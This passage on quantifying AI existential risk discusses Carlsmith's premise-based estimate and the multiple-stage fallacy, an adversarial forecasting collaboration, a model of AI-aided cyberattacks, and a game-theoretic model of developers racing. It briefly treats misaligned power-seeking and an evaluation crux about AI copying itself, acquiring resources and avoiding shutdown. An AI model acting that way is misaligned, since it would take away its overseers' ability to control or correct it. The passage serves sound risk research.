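Carlsmith's breakdown of the risk into premises has helped organize research. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to his premises. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate of the risk. He put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build at 0.1 percent and asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that none of the leading defenses of instrumental convergence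 establishes it in a strong enough form. Carlsmith's report may not have prompted that paper, but Thorstad had already raised the question when he reviewed the report.

People can also give different numbers because they interpret a premise differently. In one online exchange, a critic offered to bet that there would be strong incentives to build these systems, and suggested counting spending of a billion dollars a year as strong. The other person gave the premise 90 percent, but had in mind much larger incentives when such systems became feasible. They agreed about present demand but disagreed about what counted as a strong incentive. Carlsmith had warned that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market.

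### Does multiplying bias the result?

Critics say Carlsmith's method produces numbers that are too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy, and it can arise in at least two ways.

People are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If six premises each deserve 98 percent, their product is 89 percent, but someone who never goes above 90 percent for any premise will get at most 53 percent.

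People also forget to update on the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones. Suppose two premises both depend on whether AI companies are careless, and there is a 50 percent chance that they are. If the companies are careless, each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, and otherwise each has a 10 percent chance. Each premise is then 50 percent likely on its own. But if the first is true, the companies are probably careless, so the second becomes 82 percent likely, and the chance that both are true is 41 percent. Someone who doesn't update would multiply 50 percent by 50 percent and get 25 percent.

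Carlsmith acknowledged both problems and added a third: a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. He therefore called the product a lower bound, which it is only if his probabilities are right, and said he would raise it by a percentage point or two. His main reply was that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. This is a weak test, because he already knew the original answer and was trying to be consistent with it, and he conceded that it did little to rule out bias.

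The reviews provide somewhat better evidence. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of the 1 percent they gave directly. This second comparison is rough, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Both direct estimates are higher than the products, as the critics expect, but this doesn't show which are closer to the truth.

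In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares used the three-premise version and gave the premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. He thought even this was probably too low. He and Lifland also objected to treating catastrophe as the outcome that requires many things to happen. If catastrophe requires six things that are each 80 percent likely, its chance is 26 percent. If survival requires six such things, the chance of catastrophe is 74 percent. The choice of structure can therefore matter more than any single probability, and people who accept Carlsmith's list of premises may not notice that they have made this choice.

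### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, after an earlier tournament had revealed large disagreements about risks to humanity. After months of trying to persuade one another, the tournament's AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 percent for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 0.38 percent (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

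The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a project that brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters. The group concerned about AI risk put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and considered only those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best questions was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study. They expected the answer to one of the top questions to close about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

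That sounds tiny, but the figure depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. If a skeptic multiplies her estimate by ten after seeing a result, it rises from 0.12 to 1.2 percent, which closes only about 5 percent of the gap in points. But the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times hers, and now it is only about 17 times hers. Percentage points are better for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, while ratios are better for judging how much a piece of evidence has changed the skeptic's mind.

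The two groups disagreed much less about the long run. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that period. The dispute is therefore partly about how soon serious harm could come. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the researchers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

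The collaboration partly located the disagreement, finding that it was mostly not about anything the groups expected to learn by 2030, but did much less to resolve it. The journal version is Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Breaking a risk into steps works better if people can observe some of the steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first divides attacks without AI into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods, and then estimates how much AI adds to the risk.

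Suppose a criminal gang makes 1,000 attempts a year. It gets into the victim's network in 10 percent of them, takes control of important files in half of those cases, and gets paid in a fifth of those. If each of the ten successful attacks costs $1 million, the yearly harm is $10 million. If AI doubles the gang's chance of getting in, the harm doubles to $20 million. If AI also triples the number of attempts, the harm rises to $60 million. The paper reports these effects separately, as uplift in efficacy and uplift in volume.

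The modelers link these quantities to AI systems' scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. Their estimates come from human experts and from language models playing the part of experts. They intend the estimates to help security teams choose defenses, evaluators design tests, AI companies decide what to release, and policymakers set limits on risk.

The model could be adequate for one of these purposes and not another. An error that doubled every estimate would not matter to a security team that only needs to know which stage of an attack AI helps most, but it would mislead a policymaker who sets a limit in dollars. Records of past attacks can help check the starting figures, but linking a test score to a gang's success still requires judgment. Agreement between the experts and the language models would be weak support for that link, because the language models have learned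 from what experts write.

### A race between AI developers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They were not trying to estimate the actual risk from AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

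A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e represents enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now faces a 1 percent risk of disaster, which subtracts 0.005. The team gains nothing, so both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

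If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

Now suppose everyone knows everything, and the leader is ahead by a margin d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − d, so winning is worth at most s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gives up if

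s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ d/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety of d/e, or 1 if d is larger than e. With a lead of d = 0.3 and e = 1, its safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. The average risk over all possible leads is 42 percent.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Range of capability µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
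|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that the race is close, has a reason to cut corners. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but large leads are less common than small ones, so knowledge increases the risk overall.

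The game is a good how-possibly explanation. It shows that rivals who can see each other's progress don't always behave more safely, though many people would expect them to because they needn't fear a secret lead. The example is relevant because real companies compete and precautions can take time.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that only the winner's precautions matter and that there is no prize for second place. It also assumes that every team has the same enmity toward every other and goes straight to the equilibrium, and that capabilities are independent and evenly spread. If the leader were always ahead by at least e, it would take full precautions and public knowledge would do no harm. Armstrong and colleagues suggested refinements such as uncertain information and enmity that differs between teams.

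They also went beyond a how-possibly claim. They wrote that the model and its variants might help with planning and regulating AI, and suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. But nobody has measured e or µ for AI companies, so a regulator can't tell which row of the table applies. They also acknowledged in a footnote that secrecy may make rivals trust each other less. Suppose e is 0.5, µ is 2 and all teams know each other's capabilities. Making capabilities private lowers the risk from 23 to 19 percent if enmity stays the same, but if secrecy raises enmity to 1, the risk rises to 33 percent.

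The advice to reduce enmity is sounder because lower enmity never increases the risk in this model, whatever the teams know. A regulator could follow it without knowing e or µ, but would still need evidence that real companies resemble the teams in the game.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. For an AI catastrophe, there are no comparable past cases and no comparable theory, so a forecaster has only her own judgment. People might still trust her if she had a good record on similar questions, but none exist. A government that restricts what people may do also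 owes them an explanation, which a guess doesn't provide.

They add that a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks without anyone finding out. They compare two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he never says less than 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster had the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

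That number is so large because very few of the questions concern rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if her estimates were right, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of that. A test made up of rare events could therefore show fairly quickly that her estimates are too high. It would not answer their other objection, since skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

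One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restricting AI development as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is a confident claim about a risk they think nobody can estimate. They promised to defend it in a later essay. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

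Several purposes of modeling fall outside their argument. They do not object to estimating existential risk as academic work, and they think such estimates may help companies make private decisions. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, as long as the milestones are well defined and mean something outside a test. Wallace and the engineer can still use Carlsmith's breakdown to see that their agreement on 2 percent is a coincidence. The racing game does not depend on any estimate of the actual risk, so it is no argument against the game that such estimates are unreliable.

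The argument applies fully when someone quotes an overall probability without the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent, three times Carlsmith's original estimate.

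Even a reliable estimate of the total risk would not be enough for a legislator to choose which measures to adopt. Carlsmith's model multiplies the probabilities of its premises, so halving any one of them halves the result, and the model can't show where effort would do the most good. The legislator would also need estimates of how much each measure would lower a premise's probability and what it would cost. Carlsmith deliberately left the choice of measures out of his report.
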